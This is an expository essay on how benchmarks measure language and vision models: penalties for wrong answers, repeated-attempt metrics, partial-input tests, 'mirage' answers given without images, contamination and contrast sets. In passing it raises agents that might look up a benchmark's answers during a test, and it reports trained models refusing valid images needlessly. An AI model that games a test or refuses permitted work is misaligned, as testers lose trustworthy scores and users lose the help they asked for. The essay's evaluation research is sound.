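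Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and abstaining earns 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

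> p − (1 − p)L

If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L when it answers. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75 per cent with a penalty of 3 points and to 90 per cent with a penalty of 9. On a four-option question, a penalty of 1/3 sets the threshold at 25 per cent, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. But a model that can rule out one distractor gains by guessing, since its expected score is 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

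Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. Once the instructions stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy too. The researchers also had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, because some of the answers they withheld were right. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy alone would therefore score them lower.

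*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, deducts one point for each wrong answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 factual questions, written by an automated system, cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all the questions. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by abstaining from every question. GPT-5 had the joint highest accuracy, at 39 per cent, but it answered about half of all the questions wrongly.

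Models now do much better. Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. The difference implies that it answered only about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly.

A penalty can separate guesses from knowledge only if the model recognises when it is guessing, and models differ a good deal in this. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, put 3,000 questions to 14 models. The questions concerned invented people, events after the model's training, obscure facts, or a document with the answer blacked out. A combined score for holding back and for giving realistic confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Nearly all the models could find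 the answer once the researchers restored the missing text, so poor reading does not explain the range.

### Asking the same question again

A tester doesn't have to rely on a model's own sense of when it is guessing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently on different attempts. If the model gets each attempt right with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of k attempts is right, pass@k, and the probability that all k are right, pass^k, are:

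> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
>
> pass^k = p^k

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions answers correctly with probability p = 0.25. It scores 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent, on pass@4 but 0.25⁴, or 0.4 per cent, on pass^4. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) notes that with five options, the probability of guessing right ten times out of ten is about one in ten million.

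A high pass@k can still be useful. A programmer who asks for four versions of a program, and can test them well, needs only one that works. But someone who asks which mushroom is edible has no such test, so pass^k is the better measure for them.

In practice, testers don't know p and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, do this by considering every set of k attempts that they could have drawn from the n they made. If c of the n attempts were correct:

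> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
>
> pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If a model is right on five of six attempts, there are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and C(5, 4) = 5 of these include only correct attempts. Its pass^4 is 5/15, or 1/3, while its pass@4 is 1 because any four attempts include a correct one.

### Humanity's First Exam

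Kelly and colleagues tested how reliably the best models answer questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model must work out how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions.

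The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three variants. A variant might rename the things in the question or rearrange the picture. It needs the same skill as the original, but the answer may differ. Images accompany 58 per cent of the questions. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools, and another model marked the answers.

The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on all four attempts. Family pass@4 requires only one correct answer among the sixteen attempts. The table gives both, along with the single-attempt score (pass@1), for six of the models.

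| Model | pass@1 | family pass@4 | family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 percentage points apart on a single attempt but more than 29 apart on family pass^4. Some of this gap comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 per cent of its attempts, and without these its family pass^4 would have been 67.4 per cent. Most of the gap arises because small error rates accumulate over sixteen attempts. If Claude Opus 5.5 had failed at random on 8.8 per cent of attempts, it would have got all sixteen right in about 23 per cent of families. It did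 better because its failures were concentrated on certain questions.

However, when one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed just one of the four questions. Among these models, the correlation between failures on questions in the same family was only 0.09 to 0.20, where 1 would mean that a model always passed or failed a family as a whole. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question accounted for 78 failed attempts, and the other three accounted for 11 in total.

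Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one put the share of perceptual errors at 72 per cent. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its family pass^4 rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on vision questions. We would expect this if, like Goldman's perceiver, the model often loses the detail before it starts to reason about what it has seen.

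Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question with pen and paper, and compared their accuracy with the models' in 19 categories. The correlation was −0.64, so the categories that people found easier tended to be harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among people's best categories and the models' worst. Only the order of the categories can be compared, because the people answered 315 candidate questions and the models' figures come from the 136 originals that survived later checks. Selecting questions that had defeated a model may also have affected the order. Still, what people find easy is a poor guide to where a model needs checking.

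### Whether an occasional failure makes the successes lucky

A correct answer is lucky, in the sense used here, only if it doesn't come from an ability to tell the truth from the relevant alternatives, and such an ability can be unreliable. A pupil who understands carrying but forgets to do it in one sum out of twenty gets the other nineteen right by carrying, so those answers aren't lucky. Similarly, a model that gets a question right on five attempts and wrong on the sixth may have the ability to answer but sometimes slip, or it may be guessing from a short list. Strict safety, the requirement that someone could not easily have been wrong by the same method, would deny that the model knows the answer in either case, even though its correct answers are lucky only if it was guessing.

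Failure rates alone can't show which explanation is right, but they can rule out some kinds of guessing. The answer to the neon sign question is a list of five colours: green, yellow, white, blue and blue. Even a model that knew the sign had only these four colours would guess the whole list correctly about once in a thousand attempts. A model that is right five times out of six must be getting the colours from the sign, and its one failure shows only that it does so unreliably.

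Counting is less clear. About 40 per cent of the cases in which a model failed a question were near misses, where the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A model that counts seven keys properly may occasionally skip one. But a model that can only estimate "about seven" and answers six, seven or eight at random will also produce near misses, and will be right a third of the time. It can distinguish seven keys from twenty, but it answers "seven" rather than "six" only by luck.

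The form of an error can indicate its cause. In 42 of the 132 cases in which a model made an error in a simple text procedure, it worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. If the written steps reflect how the model reached its result, it seems to have had the ability but failed at the last step.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the ability. Family pass@4 is weak support for this, since blind guessing on four-option questions would score 99 per cent. Their better evidence is that, in almost every family, models solved at least one question on three or more of six attempts, which is hard to do by guessing when an answer is a list of colours. But this shows only that the models can handle one version of the question. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model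 failed on all six attempts, and in those cases the model may well lack an ability that the version requires.

We also shouldn't demand more of models than of people. On the 136 originals in the final benchmark, individual people were right 90.8 per cent of the time. If they made mistakes independently at that rate on every attempt, they would get all sixteen answers right in only about 21 per cent of families, yet no one would conclude that they can't count mugs. Nobody ran that test on people, and they might well make fewer mistakes with practice.

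In other cases, luck is the better explanation. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, describe a five-option mathematics problem that Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered correctly with E. They then presented the problem in seven other ways that kept its meaning, for example by putting the equation before the question or translating it into Chinese. The model answered E twice and A three times, and twice gave no usable answer. Blind guessing would produce one or two correct answers in seven, so the original success is little evidence that the model could solve the problem. More generally, across two sets of competition mathematics problems, Bao and colleagues found that even among problems a model had answered correctly, its answers tended to vary more on those that were difficult for other models.

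### Shortcuts that work every time

Repeating a question exposes lucky guesses only if the guesses vary between attempts. A model that answers C whenever it doesn't know the answer will give the same answer every time. If C is right on a quarter of those questions, the model scores 25 per cent on them on both pass@4 and pass^4, while a model that guesses afresh among four options each time scores 0.4 per cent on pass^4. The tester can prevent this by shuffling the options between attempts, so that the right answer isn't always C.

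Shuffling the options doesn't help with the model that picked the platypus because it had the longest description, since the longest option is still the longest wherever it appears. If that option is correct on 70 per cent of the questions, the model will score 70 per cent on pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4, and correcting for guessing will give an estimate that it knows 60 per cent of the answers. A penalty for errors won't make the model abstain if it is confident in its choices. Families of variants don't help either if the test-writer gives the right answer the longest description in all of them.

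Memory can produce the same steady success. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The same habit would give the right answer to the original riddle every time.

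## Withholding the question or the image

A tester can hide the question to catch the model that picks the longest option. Suppose the model sees the otter, the bat, the hedgehog and the platypus with its long description, but not the question about laying eggs. Without a shortcut, it can only guess. If it still picks the platypus, and scores far above chance on the other items with their questions hidden, something in the options probably reveals the answers. Researchers call a test that withholds something essential a partial-input test.

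### Setting up the test

The tester should remove something that nobody could answer the question without, such as the passage in a reading test or the picture in a vision test. If she removes a picture, she can send the question alone, attach a blank image, or attach the picture from another question. *MedLVR* (2026) reports two of these checks on automatically generated medical questions. The vision model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 60.3 per cent correctly with the right image, 28.4 per cent with no image, and 33.7 per cent with a random image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The model scored about five percentage points higher with a wrong image than with none, perhaps because some questions have an answer that is typical of that kind of image.

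She can then run the model under test to see how much it can do without the missing part, or she can train a guesser. To train a guesser, she follows the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019). She cuts every example in the benchmark's training and test sets down to the chosen part, trains a new model on the cut-down training set, and scores it on the cut-down test set.

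Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The model picked the right option 23 per cent of the time, which rose to 41 per cent after it was trained on other options from the benchmark. A low score from a model without such training is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has no cues that give away the answers.

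Finally, she needs a score to compare with. Chance level is enough if the right answers are evenly spread. If two-thirds of them are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 67 per cent, so the guesser has to beat that score instead. Untrained models can also fall below chance. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), two small vision models scored 21.9 per cent on four-option medical questions without the images, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position.

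### Inference without the premise

Some of the best-known partial-input results come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0 per cent of the test examples in SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Without the premise, a classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which would have scored 34.3 per cent.

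The cues came from the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses. They read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many seem to have looked for the quickest way. For a false sentence, they used "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping, and because many captions described dogs, they wrote about cats. For a true one, they called the dog an "animal" and said it was "outdoors". Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same test on ten datasets and, on six of them, scored higher than they would have by always guessing the most common label.

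Gururangan and colleagues also split the SNLI test set by whether their classifier had answered correctly. The best of three leading systems, which read both sentences, scored 93.4 per cent on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7 per cent on those it got wrong. The researchers concluded that such systems relied heavily on the cues.

### Answering from the options alone

Chandak and colleagues found similar problems in the multiple-choice benchmarks that developers use for current language models. They trained Qwen3-4B on only the answer options from each benchmark's training set, or from half of the test set if there was no training set, and scored it on held-out items. The last column of the table shows the scores after the correction for guessing.

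| Benchmark | Chance level | Score from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

Two of these benchmarks are revisions meant to remove shortcuts. The guesser scored 87 per cent on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, and higher still on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of it. TruthfulQA originally had four options per question, and a model could score well by choosing the odd one out. Its developers cut the options to two, which removed that shortcut but evidently not others.

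MMLU-Pro has the same weakness for a different reason. It adds distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU questions, raising the number of options from four to ten. Random guesses are therefore much less likely to be right, yet the guesser's raw score rose slightly and its corrected score almost doubled. Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by a model are easier to tell from right answers written by people. In another imitation of MMLU, a model wrote the questions and all the options, and the guesser scored 61 per cent.

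A good score from the options alone doesn't always mean that the options are faulty. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, without training them for the task, and told them to use any strategy necessary. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read the reasoning that some models wrote before answering.

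Some correct answers given without the question relied on shallow reasoning. Given only the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The hidden question was which would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle.

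In other cases, a model tried to work out the missing question and then answered it. On ARC, its reconstruction matched the meaning of the original in 83 per cent of the cases it answered correctly and 9 per cent of those it answered wrongly. A model that reconstructs a question about heat and answers it correctly is using its knowledge of science, even if that is not the knowledge the examiner wanted to test. But Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule out that models had seen the questions during training, so the reconstructions might partly come from memory.

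### Removing the options instead

A tester can stop a model from exploiting the options by not showing them. In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. They compared this with multiple choice on difficult problems from MATH, where a program can mark written answers reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the program and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, answer matching scored 0.97 even with a very small model as the marker, while multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85 per cent of the cases where multiple choice gave the wrong mark, it gave a point to a model that had failed to produce the answer by itself.

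Removing the answer options also affects which model looks best. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores dropped by over 20 per cent without the options, and several models changed places in the ranking. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because options also help a model that works out the answer. If it miscalculates 17 × 24 as 398 and 398 isn't among the options, it can detect the error and try again. Chandak and colleagues saw models doing this.

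Answer matching works only if the question has one right answer that a model could reach without seeing the options. "Which of the following is correct?" can't be answered without them. Filtering out unsuitable questions removed more than half of MMLU-Pro and left far fewer questions on law, history and psychology. Written answers also don't test a model against specific alternatives. A model that writes "Ulan Bator" has chosen it over every other city, but it might have switched if someone had suggested Astana.

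### The Mirage study

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories and sent them to vision models without attaching an image or saying that one was missing. They counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

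The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate and exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. Three models asked to name a celestial object answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. Across the five kinds, it reported diseases much more often than normal findings, and some of the diseases, such as heart attacks and melanomas, would need urgent treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis with no basis.

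The mirage rate measures how often a model writes as if it could see. To measure accuracy, Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. They divided the accuracy without visual input by the accuracy with it and called the result the mirage score. Without the visual input, the models retained 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

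They also trained a text-only, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

This is strong evidence that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without using the X-rays. It doesn't show that the other models did so, and the comparison with the radiologists is hardly fair, because they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. Some of what the guesser learned may be sound medicine. If a finding is common in patients with a certain history, that history makes the finding more likely, though it can't establish whether a particular patient has it.

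GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the image was removed without warning. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored higher without the warning in 23 subjects and lower in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as though it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. The added instruction also told the model to write its reason for the answer, so the warning may not account for the whole difference. Still, a tester who uses only the version with the warning may underestimate how much a model can do without images.

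### How much accuracy chance retains

The mirage score does not correct for guessing. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent with images on a four-option benchmark and has no shortcut. Without the images, it guesses and scores 25 per cent, so it retains 25/70, or 36 per cent, of its accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, it would retain 50/70, or 71 per cent. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology set VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes-or-no questions, so its mirage score would have been high even if none of them could be answered from the text alone.

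We can correct for this by subtracting the chance level c from both accuracies, where a₀ is the accuracy without images and a₁ is the accuracy with them:

> share retained above chance = (a₀ − c) / (a₁ − c)

The model in the example now retains nothing, as it should. Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to apply the correction to three models on two of the benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, has five options per question. MMMU-Pro has a ten-option version and a four-option version, and Asadi and colleagues describe theirs as having four.

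| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Retained | Retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

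Even after the correction, the models retain about a third to two-thirds of their accuracy without images, which is far too much for tests of vision. The figures also weaken the paper's claim that every model scored more without images on every benchmark than it gained from having them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9 per cent without images and gained 39.9 points from them. It also scored lower than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without images and higher with them.

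The results depend on the model as well as the benchmark. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tested four much smaller models on medical benchmarks, including VQA-RAD, and reported that they could solve very few of the questions from text alone.

### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning method called B-Clean. The tester runs all the models without the images, removes every question that at least one of them answers correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 75 per cent of MMMU-Pro, 74 per cent of MedXpertQA-MM and 77 per cent of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark.

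Many of these questions may have had nothing wrong with them. If three models guess independently on four-option questions, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent, of the questions. With five options, the figure is 49 per cent. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a perfect benchmark. It would keep most of the good questions if it ran each model several times and removed only the questions that the model answered correctly more often than chance.

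The questions left after cleaning aren't a neutral sample either. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5 per cent to 15.4 per cent after cleaning. The questions have up to five options, so blind guessing would score at least 20 per cent. This could happen if cleaning removes questions where the text points to the right option and keeps those where it points to a wrong one. A model that still relies on the text when it has the image would then do worse than chance. The remaining questions may also be harder. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

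Even that comparison is fragile. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the models that swapped places were no more than 2 points apart after cleaning, on about 500 questions or fewer. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points before cleaning, and the two were practically level afterwards.

### Teaching models to notice a missing image

A later paper, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah and colleagues, 2026), tests a way to stop mirages from reaching users. A separate program measures how well the image matches the question and withholds the answer if the match is poor. Across ten subject areas, 14 vision models had mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0 per cent, and the program cut the rate to 7.5 per cent.

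Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, blame the way developers train these models. Training reduces a model's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. They compare the best model that ignores images with the best model of any kind. With A for the answer, Q for the question and V for the image, the difference between their average losses is:

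> L(ignores images) − L(best) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H stands for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is given what follows the bar. Suppose that 95 of every 100 bananas in the training images are yellow and the rest are green. The question "What colour is the banana?" leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit if the colours were equally common. Using the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.29 bits per question, so training does little to make the model use the image.

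Ordinary training also contains no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss does not penalise mirages. Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models on each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. The model had to decline to answer unless the image was the right one. They also trained the part that connects images to the language model to distinguish the right image from wrong ones. Across ten base models, the mirage rate for blank and wrong images fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan.

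The trained models also declined some questions they should have answered. In four training runs of one model, the rate of needless refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25 per cent of valid images. A hospital might accept a few such refusals in exchange for fewer invented findings, but refusing one valid image in four would make the model hard to use.

A missing image is also easier to detect than one too degraded to use. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) gradually degraded medical images and recorded when the model MedGemma began to answer "I don't know". At the level of degradation the paper treats as the breaking point, the model declined to answer 84 per cent of the questions about blurred retinal images, but only 35 per cent of those about retinal images with added noise. It almost never declined to answer questions about images of skin lesions.

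### Whether a model ignores what it could do without

Average accuracy does not show how removing images affects a model's answers to individual questions. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 vision models on questions from Japanese licensing exams with and without the images, and recorded for each question whether the model was right both times, only with the image, only without it, or neither time. Removing the images lowered the commercial models' accuracy by 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 points on the public health nurses' exam. A small drop in accuracy can mean that the images made no difference, or that they helped on some questions and hurt on others.

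Questions that a model answers correctly both with and without the image are the hardest to interpret, because the model may have ignored the image or used it to reach an answer it could also have guessed. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in the internal activity of two vision models. It labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave it in similar words with and without the image, and found that simple classifiers could predict this label from the activity better than chance. But the label doesn't show whether the model used the image. A model that would guess that a banana is yellow without the image may still use the image when it is available, and its answer would be labelled a mirage either way.

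*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) makes the same point about inference with a thought experiment. A person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways has to rely on those giveaways if we hide the context, but she may still do the task properly if we show her everything. Similarly, a radiologist who can guess a likely diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms may still examine the X-ray.

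They tested this on RoBERTa, a small 2019 language model they had trained on SNLI and a related dataset. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then kept each hypothesis and rewrote its context so that the right label changed. One hypothesis said that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking an ox in a lush green field, so the hypothesis was false. In the new premise the ox was carrying her through the Sahara, so it was true. A model that read only the hypothesis would still give the old label, which was now wrong.

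Srikanth and Rudinger edited 600 examples in this way. On the 300 from SNLI, RoBERTa chose the new label 76 to 90 per cent of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42 per cent when the edit turned an open hypothesis into a true one. Its average was about 73 per cent, compared with 91 per cent on the ordinary test. The model clearly used the premise, so the cues alone don't explain its high score. The 18-point fall could mean that the cues still misled it in some cases, or that the edited examples were harder.

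To find out whether a model uses a part of the input that it can answer without, a tester should restore that part and change it so that the right answer changes. For a vision model, this means asking the same question about a different picture. The tester can also keep the right answer the same and move the cue, for example by giving the long description to the otter instead of the platypus. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses this second method on models that read the record of an AI agent's work and identify where the agent went wrong. It moves a cue to another place in the record but leaves the agent's error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

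A benchmark can be flawed even when a partial-input test fails to beat chance. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial version of SNLI. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, chosen so that only the pair revealed the label. A model that sees one sentence learns nothing about the label from its code word, but a model that sees both can score 100 per cent without understanding either sentence.

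They found a milder case in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1 per cent, and 74.6 per cent when they added just the last noun of the premise. The added noun let it solve 15 per cent of the examples that had seemed free of cues. For instance, it learned to label "The young boy is crying" as false when the noun was "camera", presumably because people in photographs often smile at the camera.

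### Answers that a model has seen or can look up

A model may also do well without the image because it has memorised the answer. Most benchmarks are public and developers train models on much of the web, so test questions often end up in the training data, a problem called contamination. A partial-input test can't distinguish contamination from a leaked cue, because a model that has memorised a question may recognise it from the options alone. Asadi and colleagues reduced this risk for their chest X-ray guesser by starting from a model released about nine months before the benchmark.

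They also found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the instructions named the benchmark. They take this as a sign that the model had learned the benchmark's patterns and perhaps some of its test questions. They may be right, but a name like MicroVQA also indicates what sort of image is missing.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Usually only the developer can do this, and the search will miss reworded or translated questions. It can also raise false alarms. If a test question quotes a famous speech, the training data will contain the speech whether or not it contains the question.

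Outsiders have to judge from a model's behavior whether it trained on a benchmark. They can give it the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to the options in their published order than in other orders. Some benchmark developers put a unique string of random characters in their files, and a model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on a copy. But none of these checks can show that a model didn't train on the benchmark, because it may have learned an answer without being able to reproduce the question, or from a copy that lacked the string.

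Testers can also write new questions after the model's training has ended and compare its scores on the old and new sets. A lower score on the new set suggests that the model memorized answers from the old one, but the new questions may also be harder. Testing a model trained before either set was written helps to settle this. If the older model scores equally well on both sets and the newer one does much better on the old set, memory is the likelier explanation. The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many points memory contributed, which a search of the training data can't provide.

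An agent that can search the web or open files may find the answers during the test, even if its training data contained none of them. The tester can block the sites that host the benchmark, keep the answer key where the agent can't reach it, and read the log of what the agent opened. But a block list will miss some copies, and an agent that opened a page with the answer might have solved the problem without it. Running the test again without web access doesn't show whether it would have, because that also removes sources the agent was allowed to use. Keeping the questions private avoids most of these problems, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are good.

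## Altering a question so that the right answer changes

A tester who suspects that a model has memorised a public question can still use the question by altering it and checking whether the model's answer changes when it should. Suppose the original reads: "Pens cost £3 each. Mia buys four and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get?" The answer is £8.

Suppose a question says that Mia buys four pens at £3 each and pays with £20, and asks how much change she gets. A tester could reword it to say that Mia hands over £20 for four pens at £3 apiece. The answer is still £8, so a model that now gets it wrong was probably relying on the original wording. But a model that remembers the gist of the question along with "£8" will pass. If the tester changes the number of pens to five, the answer becomes £5, and the model has to redo the calculation. It can still do this without reading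 the question properly, because multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the result from the last one works for any number of pens.

The tester can also replace "each" with "a pair". Four pens now cost £6, so Mia gets £14 back. A model that picks out the numbers and ignores the words between them will answer £8 to both versions, so the tester can detect it using the altered one.

Goldman could only imagine what Sam would believe if Trudy were standing in Judy's place, but we can run the equivalent test on a model by changing the question and checking whether its answer changes correctly. The two versions of the pen question form a matched pair, meaning two items that differ in one relevant respect, so that the right answer differs too. New values can be just as revealing if the tester picks ones for which a particular faulty method gives the wrong answer, as 17 × 24 does for the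 pupil who never carries. Rewording a question can't show whether a model would respond correctly to such changes, because the old answer stays true.

### Scoring both questions together

Suppose a test has 100 matched pairs of yes-or-no questions. The right answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other. A model that always answers "yes" gets 100 of the 200 questions right, or 50 per cent. If a point requires both answers in a pair to be right, it scores 0. A model that guesses at random averages 50 per cent by question and 25 per cent by pair. A model that can tell the questions apart in 60 of the pairs, and answers "yes" to both in the other 40, scores 80 per cent by question and 60 per cent by pair.

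Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made this a general method for language benchmarks. Experts took items from ten existing datasets and changed each one slightly, usually so that the right answer changed. In one sentence, Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once NASA had picked her as an astronaut. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. For a dataset with pictures, they sometimes replaced the picture instead of the words. They call the altered versions of an item its contrast set, and a model passes only if it is right on every one:

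> for every item x′ in the contrast set of x, the model's answer to x′ is the right answer to x′

The models, which were among the best of their time, scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the altered items than on the original tests. Depending on the dataset, they got every item right, including the original, in between 8.0 and 78.8 per cent of the sets.

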